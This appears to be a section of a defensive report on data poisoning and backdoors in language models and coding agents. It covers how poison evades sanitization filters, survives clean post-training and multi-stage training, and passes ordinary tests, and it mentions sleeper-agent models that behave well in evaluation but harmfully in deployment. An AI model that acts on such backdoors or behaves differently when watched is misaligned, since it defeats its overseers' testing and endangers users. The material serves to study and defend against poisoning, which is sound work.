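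### Removing outliers and duplicates

Poisoned samples often look unlike the rest of the data, so an obvious defence is to remove the oddest samples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang first posted in 2018, tested five filters that do this. One discarded the samples that were farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbours. The filters defeated every existing attack the researchers tried.

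The researchers then designed attacks to get past the filters. An attacker can beat the neighbour test by submitting six copies of one sample, because each copy then has five neighbours at a distance of zero. Other filters discard samples that are too far from the average of their class, so the researchers looked for the most harmful samples within the permitted distance. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

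Those attackers could see the clean training data, which would have been hidden from them if the dataset were closed. They also attacked simple linear models and wanted to cause errors everywhere. So the result is weak evidence about what outsiders can do to a private dataset, but it is a good reason to distrust a filter that a company has tested only against attackers who don't try to evade it.

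Removing duplicates would catch the six copies, so the attacker would have to make the samples differ from one another without making any of them odd. To do this, Hu and colleagues had a language model write each poisoned document on one of 10,000 technical topics in one of 50 styles, such as a changelog or a forum answer, which allows 500,000 combinations. Their most effective documents stated the link between the trigger and the command as if it were a routine technical fact, so they had no unusual format for a filter to detect.

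Filters probably catch some kinds of poison much better than others. Zhang, Rando and colleagues didn't test any filters in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), but they think a filter for improbable text may catch gibberish and a toxicity filter may catch examples of harmful answers. They expect most filters to miss documents that recommend one brand of printer over another, because these are ordinary English.

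A filter may also need to catch nearly all the poison. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker has placed 10,000, the filter must remove more than 97.5% of them. Mistakes with clean text do less harm. Ten trillion tokens would fill about 6 billion documents of 1,680 tokens each, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag about 60 million. That is too many for people to read, but the developer could discard them all and lose only 1% of its text.

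### Limits on one account or source

Capping the number of documents each website can contribute forces an attacker to use more websites, just as limiting spam reports per account forces them to use more accounts. With a cap of ten documents per website, an attacker would need 25 websites to place 250 documents. The attack by Hu and colleagues at a poisoning rate of 0.1% used about 500,000 documents, which would require 50,000 websites.

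The cap is harder to apply to a large platform where anyone can publish. A limit of ten documents for a whole code-sharing site would exclude nearly everything on it. If the limit applies to each author instead, the attacker can register more accounts.

NSA also suggests combining several models so that poison affects only some of them. Suppose the axle manufacturer has eleven inspectors, trains a separate crack detector on the photographs each of them labelled, and accepts the majority verdict. One dishonest inspector would then control only one of the eleven votes. But a supplier that dabbed yellow paint on its sound axles could influence all eleven detectors if its axles went to every inspector. Each detector would also learn from far fewer photographs, and a company that trains large language models could hardly afford to train eleven.

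### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The NSA recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This guidance came out five months before Souly and colleagues reported that the amount of clean data made little difference to simple backdoors. The advice is better suited to false claims without a trigger, provided the added data covers the same subject.

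Clean training after the poisoning may do more to weaken a backdoor. Using three ways of mixing poison into the training batches, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the trigger made it switch to German almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly in all three cases, but at different rates. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers declined to draw conclusions from three cases about what makes a backdoor last.

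A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested post-training, which these experiments left out. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean example answers and applied DPO with clean preferences.

| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
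| Gibberish in place of an answer | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of replies |
| The model repeats its private instructions | Yes | Survived; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| A preference for one product or one false fact | No | Survived |

The gibberish attack also survived when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

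They tested the false preferences by checking which of two prepared answers the model found more probable. Like the multiple-choice tests in the experiment on users' ratings, this doesn't show how often the model would produce the falsehood when answering freely. The paper does include one free answer, in which the largest model wrote that California is bigger than Texas.

The attack on refusals may have failed because safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, which compete with the poison. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a trigger for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models weren't capable enough to give coherent harmful answers. The trigger still often made those models' replies incoherent, so post-training hadn't fully erased the poison's effect.

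In the agents trained by Hu and colleagues, post-training hardly weakened the strongest backdoor. Its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Success was low before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format, so a company that tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. When the poisoned documents imitated conversations instead of stating the link as a fact, the final success rate was 3.2%. The researchers suggest that training on clean conversations can overwrite a learned way of responding, but doesn't correct false information the model has learned about which command a situation calls for. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, so their results may understate what a better-designed attack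 could do.

### Poison at more than one stage

An attacker may also poison a later training stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples. Of these, 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

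Clean preference training then reduced this to almost nothing, which supports the argument of He and colleagues that later stages can overwrite earlier poison. The result changed when the preference data was poisoned too. These are the success rates for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, after DPO:

| Refusals poisoned | Preferences poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
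| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the last row as a better use of the same 1.5% budget than the second row. But the two figures are percentages of different datasets, so the attacker may not have used the same number of samples in both cases.

With PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, poisoning only the refusals or only 5% of the preferences had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. This suggests that clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor from the poisoned refusals without removing it.

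The attacker needs access to both stages and has to use the same trigger in each. When the researchers simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later attack mostly determined the result. A single contractor at a supplier that provides both example answers and ratings might be able to poison both stages alone. Adding a clean stage between the two can help. When a round of clean DPO followed the poisoned refusals, training with the poisoned reward model didn't revive the backdoor.

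Some reinforcement learning scores answers with a program instead of people's preferences. Sanderson and colleagues consider this method robust to poisoned preferences because it uses no preference data. An attacker would have to tamper with the scoring program or the tasks instead.

### How a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger is in the input and somebody recognises the result as wrong. Testers have almost no chance of guessing a trigger that is rare enough. A random string of ten lower-case letters, for example, is one of about 140 trillion possibilities, so a million guesses would have less than one chance in 100 million of including it.

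A poisoned model can look normal in testing. The largest poisoned models made by Hu and colleagues scored slightly higher than a clean model, so a company that looked only at the scores might have preferred them. After pretraining, they averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. As finished agents, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6%.

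Testers who looked for dangerous commands would have had a better chance. On versions of the tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. At 0.06%, about 5,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But on another set of ordinary requests, the rate was 0.0%.

Some triggers are more natural than a random string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that behave well during evaluation but harmfully when they detect a certain context, such as the current year in their instructions. A company can't rule out a date trigger if it never changes the date in its tests. The file-path trigger used by Hu and colleagues also worked with paths that weren't in the poisoned data. That makes the trigger more dangerous but also gives testers more chances to set it off by accident.

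The NSA advises operators to suspect an attack if a model's performance changes abruptly, and ordinary drift if it changes slowly. This advice helps detect attacks that make the model worse for everybody, but it helps much less with backdoors or slow poisoning of a frequently retrained model. The tests Cursor runs before each release would have the same weakness if they measured only general quality.

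Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoor has to end in a command that downloads and runs a script. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, block that type of command or ask the user to confirm it. These measures don't remove the backdoor, and they would be much less effective if it made the agent add a subtle flaw to the code it was asked to write.

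### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try to recover it from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that relies on models memorising some of their training data:

1. It tries to get the model to reproduce poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in them.
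3. It ranks these as possible triggers by how they change the model's outputs and its attention, the internal process that determines which parts of the input influence each other.

The scanner and two other methods have produced these results:

| Method | What it finds | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggers that produce a fixed output | 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) | None among 13 clean models |
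| Probes of a model's internal activity | Signs that the model is about to misbehave | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the threshold |
| Comparison of the meaning of replies | Replies that differ from normal ones | 92.5% accuracy | None reported |

Only the first method recovers triggers. It also found a working trigger for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, which is a more varied behaviour. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

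Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thirteen (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). For a company that releases 14 checkpoints a day, a 1% rate would mean about one false alarm a week, and a 20% rate would mean nearly three a day.

AUROC, the measure used for the probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, not the share of bad cases detected. The researchers who tested the probes had also built the backdoors themselves. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), the source of the figure for comparing replies, tested a single poisoned model. Accuracy also counts missed bad replies and false alarms together. If half the tested replies were bad, 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms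 would mean that the detector missed 15% of the bad ones. Both methods need the trigger to be present, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for showing that it is safe before release.

A search can also come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeatedly wrote a hateful phrase when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and similar phrases, but none set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues likewise found that their models usually ignored strings that resembled the trigger. A close guess is still useful to a company that can search its training data for related words.

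### Going back to an earlier version

Once a company finds a backdoor, it can replace the model with an earlier checkpoint, but only if it still has a clean one. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through pretraining, and the model learns the backdoor after about 100 of them. The company would have to go back to about 40% of the way through pretraining, and even that checkpoint would have learned from some of the poisoned documents.

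The results from Sanderson and colleagues give another reason to restart training from an earlier stage than seems necessary. If a company found a backdoor after preference training and repeated only that stage, it might be starting from a fine-tuned model that was also poisoned. The new version might pass its tests until someone poisoned a later stage.

Going back can't undo harm that users have already suffered. In the attack Hu and colleagues designed, the attacker can change the script at the web address at any time, so someone who finds the command during testing might follow the address, see a harmless script and conclude that nothing is wrong.

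### How closure affects defence

Closure gives the company an advantage in filtering and testing. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The attacker can't revise a document once the dataset is frozen, but the company can apply detection methods invented after the attacker wrote it.

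The company has this advantage only if it keeps the data. If a coding assistant's developer deletes users' reactions soon after each update, it can't search them a month later. Continuous retraining also lets the attacker respond to each new checkpoint, so the defender no longer acts last.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the company's work:

| Check | The company | Outsiders with the weights but not the data | Outsiders with only the product |
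|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for a suspected trigger | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain without a suspicious source | Yes | No | No |
| Examine the model's weights and internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try possible triggers as prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that publishes its model's weights but not its training data, as Meta did with Llama, lets outside researchers check more than one that only sells access to a chatbot. Researchers who found a suspicious response from a chatbot couldn't tell whether it came from poisoned data, a harmless page or chance.

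A company can keep its training data private and still allow an independent check, by letting an auditor examine the data on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. This would give less protection than publishing the data, because one auditor will try fewer ways of looking for poisoned data than many researchers would, but customers wouldn't have to rely only on the company's word.

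### What evidence to request

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers of the joint guidance. Many of these organisations will use models that somebody else trained. NSA advises such customers to review a provider's security claims before accepting a model, and says providers should ideally describe their filtering and show test results.

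It also suggests asking for a formal certificate that the provider's systems are free from known compromised data. This is weak evidence, since a provider that had never searched for poison could honestly sign it. An assessor can ask for more specific evidence:

| Subject | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the data | Logs of the check before each training run, including failures | A statement that the data is encrypted |
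| Filters | The share of test poison they caught, when the testers knew how the filters worked | The total number of documents removed |
| Survival | Results after every training stage for harmless backdoors that the company planted itself | Good scores on general benchmarks |
| Trigger searches | Detection and false-alarm rates on models of similar size | A single scan that found nothing |
| New feedback | Fresh tests each time users' data enters training | Tests of the original release |
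| Recovery | A rehearsal that restored an old checkpoint and traced a planted sample to its source | A written plan |

Zhang and colleagues proposed that a developer plant backdoors in a large training run by adding harmless triggers at several poisoning rates, then test which still work at the end. This would measure how well poison survives in the company's own pipeline, and the developer could publish the result without revealing the rest of its data.
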